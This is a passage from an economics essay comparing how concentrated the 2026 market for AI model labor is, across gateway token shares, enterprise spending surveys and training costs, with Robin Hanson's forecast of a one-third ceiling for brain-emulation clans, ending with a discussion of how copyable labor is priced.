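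Further training, however, can divide a lineage more sharply than a career would divide a clan, since it can turn one base model into both a legal specialist and a programmer. Copies of the same released model are therefore probably more alike than members of a clan, but different released models within a lineage may vary more than clan members do.

The last difference is that the people to be scanned already exist, whereas someone has to build each new base model. Billions of people could in principle be scanned, and the runner-up for any job would probably be almost as good as the best and already know how to work. Cursor began building its own base model with SpaceX's hardware, while Harvey, a company valued at $15.5 billion, built its first model on Moonshot's existing base.

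## How concentrated AI labor is in 2026

By most measures of AI labor, the largest supplier's share is above the one-third ceiling that Hanson forecast for clans, but which supplier is largest depends on the measure. DeepSeek leads in tokens on the gateway OpenRouter, Anthropic leads in spending on a rival gateway, and OpenAI led in a survey of large companies published in January. The measures cover different customers, and some count tokens while others count dollars.

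### Tokens and requests on OpenRouter

Open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of December 1, 2025, and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Closed-weight models still received nearly three quarters of the spending, according to OpenRouter. Total traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to about 250 trillion over the same period, so closed-weight models processed roughly fifteen times as many tokens as a year earlier, even though their share fell.

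The leading model's share rose too. In the first of those weeks, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast led with 652 billion tokens, or 12%. In the second, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 100 trillion, or 40%, which was more than the other nine models in the top ten combined (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek，刷新纪录*).

Shares by developer have changed just as much. In a snapshot from late 2025, OpenRouter (2025) listed xAI first with 28.6% of tokens, followed by Google with 19.6%, Anthropic with 13.2%, and OpenAI with 9.5%, while DeepSeek had 5.4%. Including smaller developers, the effective number of developers was about 6.3. In the week ending December 6, 2026, two DeepSeek models together had 42.2% (刘, 2026, *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一*). That share limits the effective number to at most 5.6, however many developers split the rest. By then xAI had no model in the top ten of OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

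DeepSeek's lead is recent. In mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was the most used model in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 first took the top spot in the week of October 19. If this model and the older V4.1 Flash share a base model, as their names suggest, models built on that base now process 42% of the tokens on OpenRouter.

DeepSeek has a smaller share of OpenRouter's requests than of its tokens. In the week ending December 6, it had 30.6% of requests, compared with 21.4% for OpenAI and 17.6% for Google. Based on that week's totals, requests to DeepSeek averaged at least 40,000 tokens, and requests to other developers averaged at most 24,000. Agents probably explain much of the difference. OpenRouter found that in October the average request had 86,200 tokens if it came from an agent and about 3,500 if it came from a human, so a developer whose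 models are popular with agents will have a larger share of tokens than of requests.

The most complete recent list of developers, from OpenRouter, also counts requests. In the week of October 19, DeepSeek received 26.5% of them, Google 20.1%, OpenAI 18.5%, the Chinese company Z.ai 10.7% and Anthropic 5.5%. The effective number of developers was about 6.1, close to the 6.3 for tokens a year earlier, though a different company led.

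Even on OpenRouter, people outside the company can't tell which developers' models did some of the work. Some developers test new models there under a false name before releasing them. "Space Bunny Alpha", for example, was the third most used model in the thirty days to late October, with 46.9 trillion tokens, and OpenRouter listed its developer only as "stealth". The rankings also leave out requests that customers choose to keep private.

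A bigger problem is that OpenRouter's data probably overstate the open-weight share of the wider market. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026), they omit developers' own services, cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps. A gateway is more useful to a company that switches between several cheap open-weight models than to one that only wants Claude and can buy it from Anthropic.

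### Why tokens and spending give different leaders

Closed-weight models can account for most of the spending but a minority of tokens because they cost more per token. If they had 22% of OpenRouter's tokens and about 74% of its spending, their average price per token was roughly ten times that of open-weight models.

Part of that gap arises because some kinds of tokens cost less than others. A provider can store, or cache, text it has just processed and charge less when an agent sends it again. On OpenRouter, a new input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one. A model that agents use mostly to reread long files can therefore have a very large share of tokens but a small share of spending.

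*中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) reports that in the week of November 16, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 had 31% of all tokens on OpenRouter but only 5.2% of customers' spending on coding. Claude Opus 5.5 led coding spending with 22%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1%. Anthropic's models also led spending in most other categories.

Vercel, which sells hosting and tools to software developers, publishes similar figures for its gateway. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but accounted for only 14% of spending. Anthropic took 64% of spending and had taken at least 61% in every month since December. In July, it had 65.1% of spending and 30% of tokens, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*.

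Anthropic kept its share on Vercel even as customers moved between its models. Claude Fable 5 fell from 13.2% of all spending in July to 4.9% in August, after nine in ten of the teams using it cut back. Those teams switched most often to Claude Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token, and its share rose to 22.5%. Anthropic's 64% is spread over several released models, so unless they all descend from one base model, no single lineage has the whole 64%.

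Revenue can understate how much an open-weight developer's models are used. When a law firm pays Harvey for Tenet, a model descended from one of Moonshot's, the money counts as Harvey's revenue. Developers' shares on a gateway also miss this use.

### Two investors, two leaders

The newest survey of business spending on AI is *2026* (2026), by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and an investor in Anthropic. The polling company Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies for the report in September (岳, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, 2026). The respondents were responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending.

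Menlo estimated shares of what businesses spend on APIs, the connections through which their own software sends requests to a model.

| Supplier | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |
| Effective number | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The effective number for 2025 is 1 ÷ (0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21²), or 3.6, assuming many tiny suppliers shared the other 12%. If one company had all of it, the number would be 3.4. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 86%.

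Menlo Ventures' earlier figures suggest that this concentration is fairly new. Its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) gave Anthropic 32% of the market, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% and Meta 9%, for an effective number of about 4.7. It also estimated that OpenAI had held half the market at the end of 2023. These figures measure usage, so they are not strictly comparable with the later spending figures.

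Open-weight models had 4% of spending and 19% of tokens in Menlo's 2026 survey, far below their share on either gateway. Of that spending, 61% went to Moonshot's Kimi models, 15% to DeepSeek, 11% to Z.ai's GLM and 7% to Meta's Llama. That gives an effective number of 2.4 developers, so spending on open-weight models is about as concentrated as API spending as a whole.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, reached a very different result. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56%. Their figures came from 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The executives expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining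 fast*.

Each investor found a company it had invested in to be in the lead, which is a good reason to be suspicious of both results. But differences between the samples could explain the results without either firm having slanted anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was not random, and they excluded start-ups that make AI coding tools. That exclusion would reduce Anthropic's share, because Anthropic is strongest in software development. According to heise's *Changing of the guard*, Menlo's mid-2025 survey covered larger American companies and well-funded AI start-ups.

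The choice of customers could explain a gap as large as the one between 27% and 56%, because spending is very uneven. Even if the excluded customers gave OpenAI nothing, they would have to account for more than half of all spending. Ramp, which provides businesses with company cards and expense software, can see what its customers pay for. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, which a survey of the world's 2,000 largest companies would mostly miss.

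Suppose the top 1% of firms by spending account for 80% of all spending, and Andreessen Horowitz missed all of them. If OpenAI had 56% of the remaining spending but only 20% of the missing firms' spending, its overall share would be 27%. Ramp's customers may not be typical, so 80% could be too high for the whole market. Still, a survey's result can depend heavily on whether it includes a few heavy spenders, and a random sample of 100 businesses from Ramp's data would include only one of the top 1% on average.

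The two surveys differ less on concentration than on who leads. Executives surveyed by Andreessen Horowitz expected 2026 shares that give an effective number of about 2.9, between Menlo's figures of 3.6 for 2025 and 2.5 for 2026.

### Counting customers instead of dollars

Ramp also reports how many businesses pay each supplier. In October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 6.3% paid SpaceX's AI division. One business can pay several suppliers, so these percentages are not market shares. Since 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, at least half of those that paid must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

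In August, VentureBeat asked companies a narrower question, which platform they mainly use to coordinate their agents, and got a different ranking. Of the 162 companies that named one, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Among companies that had OpenAI's platform somewhere in their systems, 69% made it their main one, compared with 38% for Anthropic's. The survey counted companies equally regardless of size, and the choice of a coordinating platform may be a poor guide to which models do most of the work.

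### Why the shares cannot be averaged

Thomas argues that the figures for revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic can't be combined into one estimate, because they can't be converted to a common unit and none covers the whole market. Companies deploy models in too many different ways for one kind of record to cover them all.

Combining DeepSeek's 42% of tokens with Anthropic's 64% of spending requires a rate of exchange between tokens and dollars. The obvious rate is the price, but multiplying each supplier's tokens by its price gives its revenue, so the token count adds no information. Downloads are even harder to convert. A company that downloaded Kimi K3 once and ran it for a year on a thousand servers would count the same as a student who downloaded it and never opened the file. Web traffic counts people who visit a chat site, so it misses agents that work through an API.

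Thomas concludes that competition authorities should rely less on market shares and look directly at effects. He calls for more research, particularly surveys, for example of what customers would do if Anthropic raised its prices by 10%. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the companies they surveyed were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year before, which suggests that many could move work elsewhere. But Wang and colleagues also thought that switching was becoming more costly. According to heise, only 11% of respondents to Menlo's mid-2025 survey had changed supplier in the previous year, while two thirds had moved to a newer model from the same supplier.

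A supplier with 55% of spending may have about as much power over its customers as one would expect from that share, or it may have less. We can't tell which from shares alone, but they are enough for a comparison with Hanson's forecast, which was also about shares.

### Against the one-third ceiling

In the worked example with 300 clans and a tail power of one, the largest clan had 16% of the labor and the effective number of clans was 24. AI labor is much more concentrated than that on every measure. Where only the leaders' shares are available, the table gives the highest effective number consistent with those shares.

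| Measure | Leader | Leader's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, spending, August 2026 | Anthropic | 64% | at most 2.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, spending, January 2026 | OpenAI | 56% | at most 3.2 |
| Menlo Ventures, API spending, 2026 | Anthropic | 55% | 2.5 |
| OpenRouter, tokens, week to December 6 | DeepSeek | 42% | at most 5.6 |
| Menlo Ventures, API spending, 2025 | Anthropic | 40% | 3.6 |
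| Marshall, main agent platform, August 2026 | OpenAI | 33% | at most 5.6 |
| Vercel, tokens, July 2026 | Anthropic | 30% | at most 11.1 |
| OpenRouter, requests, week of October 19 | DeepSeek | 26.5% | 6.1 |

The leading AI company's share exceeds the one-third ceiling in all four measures of spending and in tokens on OpenRouter. It is below the ceiling in requests on OpenRouter and tokens on Vercel, and almost exactly at it in VentureBeat's survey, where 53 of 162 companies chose OpenAI. Single models' shares of spending are also below the ceiling, with Opus 5 at 22.5% on Vercel in August.

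Hanson's ceiling was for a clan's share of all ems, and the closest AI equivalent to a count of ems is probably tokens. Spending is closer to a clan's share of wages. The choice between the two measures would matter less in his forecast, because competition would push most wages down towards the cost of running a copy. Today's closed-weight models cost several times as much per token as open-weight ones, so the company whose models process the most tokens may not be the one that customers spend the most on.

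The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Hanson, because much of this spending is on one occupation, software development. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. On OpenRouter, software accounted for 40.2% of spending, about twice as much as the next category. Hanson's ceiling applied only to the economy as a whole, and by his comparison with brands, the leader in a single occupation would have 61%.

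Menlo estimated that businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding products in 2026. Two companies together received 70% of that spending, and one coding assistant accounted for more than half of the total, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). Some of the remaining 30% also goes to the large labs, because independent coding products often run on their models.

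The leader varies by occupation, as Hanson expected. Wang and colleagues found OpenAI ahead in general chatbots, company knowledge and customer support, and Anthropic ahead in software development and data analysis. But the same three companies compete for first place in nearly every area, which keeps their overall shares large.

The broadest spending figure does not clearly pass the test either. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 69% of the $177 billion that businesses spend on using AI, including applications and APIs, up from 50% a year earlier. Menlo does not give each company's share. If the 69% is split as API spending is, Anthropic has about 40% of the total. A more even split could leave all three below a third.

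### What none of these measures counts

The figures above cover only labor that somebody bought. When Anthropic set 1,000 copies of its own model to work on Fermat's Last Theorem, the tokens were neither recorded by a gateway nor paid for by a customer. Such internal work could be large. Menlo puts spending on model development at $102.5 billion a year, compared with $177 billion for deployment. If a tenth of the development spending went on running finished models for the developers' own staff, it would roughly match the $10 billion that businesses spend on coding products from companies other than the labs. Counting internal work would probably make AI labor look more concentrated, because the companies with the most hardware can run the most copies for themselves.

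Models that companies host themselves would have the opposite effect. If a bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it in its own data center, that use doesn't appear in any gateway's count. A survey may miss it too, if the bank's executives think of the spending on chips and electricity as a hardware cost. An unknown amount of work by open-weight lineages therefore goes uncounted.

China's domestic market may be the largest omission. According to TechRadar, China uses more than 140 trillion tokens a day, so in a week it uses about four times as many as OpenRouter processed in its busiest week. Menlo surveyed only American companies, and Andreessen Horowitz covered Asia only through very large firms. If Chinese developers supply most of the AI labor in China, as seems likely, American companies have a much smaller share of the world's tokens than of American spending. The largest single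 share could rise if DeepSeek is as popular in China as it is on OpenRouter, or fall if several Chinese companies divide the market evenly.

OpenRouter's figures also leave out consumer apps. A year ago, Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce assumed around 19 trillion tokens a day, more than three times what OpenRouter then handled in a week. Gateways like OpenRouter are a small part of business use, too. 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) gives open-weight usage in Menlo's report as 2.9 quadrillion tokens a month. If that is 19% of all usage, the total is about 15 quadrillion, and OpenRouter's traffic in late November was equivalent to only about 7% of it. DeepSeek's 42% share of OpenRouter would then be about 3% of the tokens Menlo was estimating.

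The value of the work is even harder to measure than the missing tokens. Nvidia offers a free version of its Nemotron 3 Ultra on OpenRouter, where it processed 4.56 trillion tokens in the week to December 7. Measures of spending leave out this use, although users presumably found it useful. An agent that retries a failed task adds to both tokens and spending without producing anything more. To compare models with clans properly, one would want to know how many hours of useful work each lineage did, but no company publishes that.

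## Why there are few suppliers: training costs and scanning costs

Sellers of copyable labor must pay a fixed cost before the first copy does any work, and the size of that cost limits how many suppliers a market can support. With brain emulations, most of the expense would go into developing the technology, which could then emulate any number of people. With language models, each new lineage needs its own training run, and the companies with the best models now spend billions of dollars a year on research. Both kinds of worker could therefore have few suppliers, but for different reasons.

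### What another clan would cost

The first em would be extremely expensive because somebody would have to develop the scanners and cell models. Very little of that work is specific to one person, so the equipment that copied the first lawyer could copy a second. For each further clan, an investor would pay for one more scan, the computing to turn it into a working model, some training for a particular job, and marketing to employers, but not for the lawyer's upbringing and education, which other people have already paid for.

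Nobody can put a reliable price on the scan, since the largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped in enough detail is about a cubic millimeter. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a scan would cost $86 billion at $1 per neuron, $860 million at one cent, and $8.6 million at a hundredth of a cent. The last figure is close to the $10 million assumed earlier for the invented bookkeeper. These figures are only illustrations, and they leave out the work of finding out how the cells behave, which could be harder than mapping them. The price would probably fall with practice.

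If one company controlled the only good scanner, it could limit the number of clans or own all of them. But it would have a strong incentive to scan anyone whose copies would earn more than the scan cost.

### What another lineage costs

The most commonly quoted figure is the cost of a single training run. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. Epoch AI estimates $490 million for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, based on 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. In an older analysis that also counted staff, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% of development costs to hardware, 29–49% to researchers and other R&D staff, and 2–6% to energy. It expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

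The final run is a small part of what a developer spends. Before it, researchers try out ideas at smaller scales, generate training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. They combined their earlier estimate for OpenAI with figures that two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed when they sold shares to the public. (Compute is the industry's word for computing power.)

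| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai | Second half of 2024 and first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | Last quarter of 2024 and first three of 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

The shares are rough. For example, MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. But all three companies spent most of the money on finding out what to train, so the price of one training run greatly understates the cost of becoming a supplier.

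Spending has grown a lot since then. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing 2026). Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, so Anthropic probably spent more on R&D compute in those six months than OpenAI did in all of 2024. In the third quarter, Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch finds that this spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

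Some of this cost is for research that a developer pays for once and uses for several lineages. Epoch AI points out that the research behind GPT-5 probably also helped OpenAI with GPT-6. Scanning technology can be reused in the same way, but an AI developer can keep much of what it learns to itself, so its next lineage costs less than a newcomer's first.

### How many suppliers a market can hold

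A standard model from economics shows how fixed costs limit the number of suppliers. Suppose buyers will take *Q* hours of work a year at a price of

P = a − bQ.

Here *a* is the most anyone would pay for an hour, and *b* is how much the price falls with each extra hour on the market. There are *n* identical suppliers, each with a fixed cost *F* and a marginal cost *c*. They compete by choosing how many hours to offer. This is a reasonable assumption for AI because suppliers have to order hardware long before they know what they can charge.

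A supplier offering *q* hours earns (P − c)q before paying its fixed cost. One more hour would bring in P − c, but it would also lower the price of the supplier's other hours by *b* each. It therefore stops expanding when P − c = bq. Since *n* suppliers together offer Q = nq hours, substituting for the price gives

q = (a − c) ÷ (b(n + 1)).

Each supplier then earns bq², or (a − c)² ÷ (b(n + 1)²), before its fixed cost. Newcomers keep entering as long as this is more than *F*, so entry stops when

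n + 1 = (a − c) ÷ √(bF).

Because of the square root, a hundredfold rise in the fixed cost cuts n + 1 only tenfold. As suppliers drop out, each remaining supplier sells more hours and earns more per hour, which helps cover the higher cost.

The bookkeeper's marginal cost was $1 an hour. Suppose nobody would pay more than $21 an hour, and buyers would take 2 billion hours a year at $1. Each extra 100 million hours then lowers the price by $1. As before, suppliers want to recover the fixed cost within a year.

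| Fixed cost | n + 1 | Suppliers | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 63 | 62 | $1.32 |
| $100 million | 20 | 19 | $2.00 |
| $1 billion | 6.3 | 5 | $4.33 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1 | $11.00 |

A larger market supports more suppliers. If there are a hundred times as many buyers, willing to pay the same range of prices, *b* falls a hundredfold and n + 1 rises tenfold. If the market and the fixed cost both grow a hundredfold, the number of suppliers stays the same.

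The model probably overestimates the number of suppliers, because it assumes fairly gentle competition. If suppliers with identical products undercut each other on price, only one can survive. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought that competition among AI developers was close to this, with prices that many observers believed barely covered the cost of running the AI models.

The formula suggests that scanning costs would not be what limits the number of em clans. A trillion ems working 2,000 hours a year would supply a million times as many hours as the bookkeeping market takes at $1, so n + 1 would be a thousand times as large. If all work were one market with the bookkeeper's prices, there would be room for about 6,300 clans at a fixed cost of $1 billion each, and about 680 at $86 billion. A trillion workers would probably drive down the value of an hour, but even if the most anyone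 would pay were $3 instead of $21, there would be room for about 215 clans at $86 billion each. Hanson's few hundred must therefore come mainly from his other reasons, above all that employers would want copies of the best people.

### When spending buys quality

The formula takes the fixed cost as given, but AI developers choose how much to spend on research. The economist John Sutton examined this kind of choice in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back by leaving the market. Technology largely determines some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient flour mill, but firms choose how much to spend on others, such as advertising and research. Sutton called the second kind endogenous, and argued that firms will spend more on them in a larger market, because a better product wins more sales there.

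Suppose we measure quality, *u*, so that buyers will pay twice as much for a product that is twice as good, and suppose that reaching quality *u* costs u^β. The exponent β says how steeply the cost rises. In a simple version of Sutton's model, where firms choose their quality and then how much to sell, the number of suppliers settles at about

n + 1/n = 2 + β/2.

This equation does not include the size of the market. If β is 4, doubling quality multiplies its cost by sixteen. *n* is then 3.7, so the market has room for three suppliers. Each spends about 7% of the market's total sales on quality, which is $7 billion in a market worth $100 billion and $74 billion in one worth $1 trillion. Growth in the market therefore leads to better products but not to more suppliers.

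The equation also implies that the market could become less concentrated if larger training runs stopped producing much better models, because a rich firm would then gain less by outspending the others. If β is 10, so that doubling the quality costs about a thousand times as much, there is room for six suppliers.

Sutton tested his theory on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Concentration could fall to low levels in large markets if firms advertised little, but in industries with heavy advertising, such as breakfast cereals, it stayed above a minimum however large the market was. The theory predicts only this minimum, so an industry can be more concentrated than the equation suggests.

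Sutton's model seems to fit the market for the most capable AI models better than the entry formula does. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*. Some of that revenue would otherwise have gone to rivals, but the whole market probably still grew faster than Anthropic's compute spending, which rose roughly fourfold a year. The entry formula would then predict more suppliers, but the effective number fell from 3.6 to 2.5 in Menlo Ventures' figures for API spending. Sutton would expect a change in that direction, though one year is too short for a real test because a new developer needs time to train a competitive model.

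The entry formula fits better for models of a fixed quality. OpenAI had a clear lead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, yet by November 2024 sixteen developers had models that ranked above the original version, according to Korinek and Vipra. Z.ai spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI on R&D compute, and by October 2026 its models were receiving 10.7% of requests on OpenRouter. A company can still enter the market quite cheaply if it stays behind the leaders, but it earns much less. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together had only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

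There would be less room for this kind of spending race among ems. Hanson estimated that the best person for a job is only about 3% more productive than the runner-up, and nobody can find someone better than the best person alive, however much they spend. Clans could still compete by spending more on training, or on the small improvements to individual minds that Hanson expected engineers to find. If those improvements were in fact large, Sutton's argument would apply to ems too, and the number of clans might stay small even in a very large economy.

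### One model for many jobs

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a language model into a large fixed cost for pretraining, a smaller fixed cost each time someone adapts the model to a new use, and a low cost for running it. The fixed costs create economies of scale, because a supplier with more customers can spread them over more use. They also create economies of scope, meaning that one supplier can serve several markets more cheaply than separate suppliers could, because the same pretrained model can be adapted into a programming assistant, a travel planner or a source of health advice.

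A large part of the difference between AI models and ems is the range of occupations each can cover. Hanson's best argument for his one-third ceiling was that one person can be the best at only so many things. But a company that has paid for pretraining has to pay only the smaller second cost to enter another occupation. This helps explain why the same three companies compete for first place in nearly every kind of office work.

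Korinek and Vipra also ask whether the market could tip, as markets for online platforms did after the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, until one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. These markets tipped because of economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data, and customers' reluctance to switch.

Network effects are much weaker for language models than for platforms, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. User data helps developers improve their models, but it is not the main source of improvement, and a lagging firm can catch up if extra data soon stops being useful. Users' reluctance to switch matters in both markets. So far, the weaker network effects make the language model market look less likely to tip toward a single firm than platform markets were.

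But unlike a platform, a developer with a better language model can use it to do research and write code for the next one, and so may pull further ahead. Korinek and Vipra say this could lead to a large monopoly if further progress does not become too difficult too quickly. Shulman's superorganisms would have a similar advantage.

Rising costs also push towards a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Korinek and Vipra observe that higher costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, while better models make the market larger, and they think it unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster. Sutton's argument implies that if developers spend more because they expect a larger market, growth in demand will raise costs too, so it can't be relied on to bring in new firms.

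Their other worry is vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production. Google designs its own chips and trains its own models, and both Google and Microsoft have built AI into their office software. Such a company can avoid adding a profit margin at every stage, which may lower prices. It can also deny rivals the chips, data or customers they need.

Anthropic's position shows how this might happen without a merger. According to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the company has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division for computing power. All four also develop their own models. They would lose a very large customer if they cut Anthropic off, but a smaller developer would have much less protection.

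### Paying for hardware years ahead

Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, according to Rubio-Licht. About $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030. The company's first filing, a week earlier, described seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that 70% of that sum, or $441 billion, is for contracts Anthropic can't cancel.

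Contracts like these can deter newcomers. In the bookkeeping example, most of the $1 marginal cost was for hardware. But a supplier that has already promised to pay for its hardware saves almost nothing by leaving it idle, so until its capacity is full, an extra copy costs it little more than electricity. A newcomer would therefore have to expect very low prices if the supplier fought for customers. The contracts also take up data centers that a newcomer might have rented. Building one is slow, and Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion.

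How much of the money is sunk depends on whether Anthropic could pass the hardware on to others. If it could rent out spare capacity for close to what it pays, the contracts would deter rivals much less. But if demand for AI fell, the hardware would lose value just when Anthropic most wanted to get rid of it.

The contracts are also a danger to Anthropic, because most of its customers can reduce their usage or leave at short notice. Kahn reports that it has been offering large customers discounts in return for fixed minimum spending over several years, and in June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is small compared with $441 billion. But long contracts with customers are a barrier to entry too, because a newcomer can't easily win a buyer who has already promised to pay someone else.

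Some evidence suggests that the supply of hardware is not the decisive barrier. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest was in principle available to others. Having to commit billions of dollars to chips before it has any customers is probably a bigger obstacle for a newcomer than a shortage of chips. Anthropic, by contrast, had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its public offering.

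### Whether talent picks the winners in AI too

Clans would be few because employers want the best originals, while lineages are few because hardly anyone can pay for a competitive one. One could object that AI developers also win by having the best people. Korinek and Vipra describe a shortage of researchers who know how to build frontier models, and say that newcomers pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. If a few hundred people have most of the good ideas, the AI market might be selecting for human talent much as Hanson's employers would.

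Money evidently wasn't enough to keep xAI or Meta among the leading AI developers. xAI's Grok-2 ranked third among developers' best models in late 2024, about a year and a half after the company's founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone with enough money could enter. A year later xAI led OpenRouter in tokens, but by December 2026 it had no model in the top ten. Meta has more money than almost any AI developer and was reportedly stockpiling hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024, but its Llama models had only about 0.3% of API spending in Menlo's 2026 survey.

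Talent is not enough either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is no use without ideas to test. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Under this formula, a developer with a tenth of a rival's R&D compute would need about 6.6 times as much research labor to keep up. A small team of exceptional people might manage that for a while, but by Hanson's estimate the best person in the world at a job is only four to five times as productive as the median. The exponents are uncertain, and a higher labor exponent would make talent more valuable. Labor here also includes AI, so a developer with more computing power can have more research labor as well as more R&D compute.

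Advantages in hardware and talent tend to go together. Researchers prefer to work where they have enough compute to test their ideas, and Korinek and Vipra note that employers use access to compute to recruit them. A company that can't afford the hardware will therefore struggle to hire the people who might have made up for the lack of it.

The objection is correct that selection matters in AI, but mostly among the few companies that can already pay for training. The results of selection would also last longer for ems. A clan descended from the best lawyer would keep her talents for as long as anyone ran the copies, and a rival could not hire them away. But AI researchers change employers, and other developers can learn from their published work or from seeing what a new model can do.

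## Subsistence wages or rents: how copyable labor is priced

A supplier that spent millions or billions on its first copy can recover the money only by charging more than each copy costs to run, but competition pushes prices down towards running cost. Hanson expected competition among ems to leave even the best workers in the world only a few extra minutes of rest per hour. Anthropic seems to charge six or seven times what it spends to serve customers, although most of the difference pays for research and very little is profit.

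### Why copies might earn only the cost of their hardware

According to the subsistence argument, another copy of a worker costs almost nothing apart from the hardware it runs on, and copies compete for work. Competition would therefore push the invented bookkeeper's wage down to her running cost of $1 an hour.

A commenter at Overcoming Bias described this as an auction in which computing time goes to the highest bidder as it becomes available. Many of the bidders are ems who would give up all their earnings to keep running, because they slightly prefer that to death. The most productive of them win and keep nothing. An em who earns more than her computing time costs will lose her job to a similar em, perhaps a copy of herself, who asks for one cent less.

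Competition among copies guarantees that the workers keep very little, but employers get cheap labor only if the supply of hardware can grow. In the auction, wages always equal the cost of hardware, but that cost need not be $1. Suppose there are only enough chips for a thousand bookkeepers, and the thousandth is worth $4 an hour to an employer. Bidding will push the price of computing up to $4, so the bookkeeper will earn $4 and still keep nothing. The owner of the chips will collect $3 an hour in rent until somebody builds more.

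Wages also can't fall below whatever the workers will accept. The uploads in Hanson's 1994 article refuse to make copies whose lives would not be worth living. The commenter thought competition would select for minds that tolerate almost anything, so this minimum would be very low. The owner of a language model doesn't need the model's agreement, so the only minimum is the running cost.

### What the best clan can charge

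In *Boost For Being Best*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson made an exception for workers who are the best in the world at their jobs. Even under the most severe competition, the best clan can charge extra for its productivity lead over the second best, which he estimated at a little over 3%. An employer who can hire the second-best clan for $1 an hour should be willing to pay about $1.03 for the best.

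Hanson converted this premium into leisure. He assumed that ems produce the most when they work 70 hours a week, or ten hours a day. With a lead of 3.3%, members of the best clan could rest for an extra 20 minutes a day and still produce as much as their closest rivals. That is two extra minutes per hour, on top of the roughly six minutes of breaks per hour that an em needs to work at its best.

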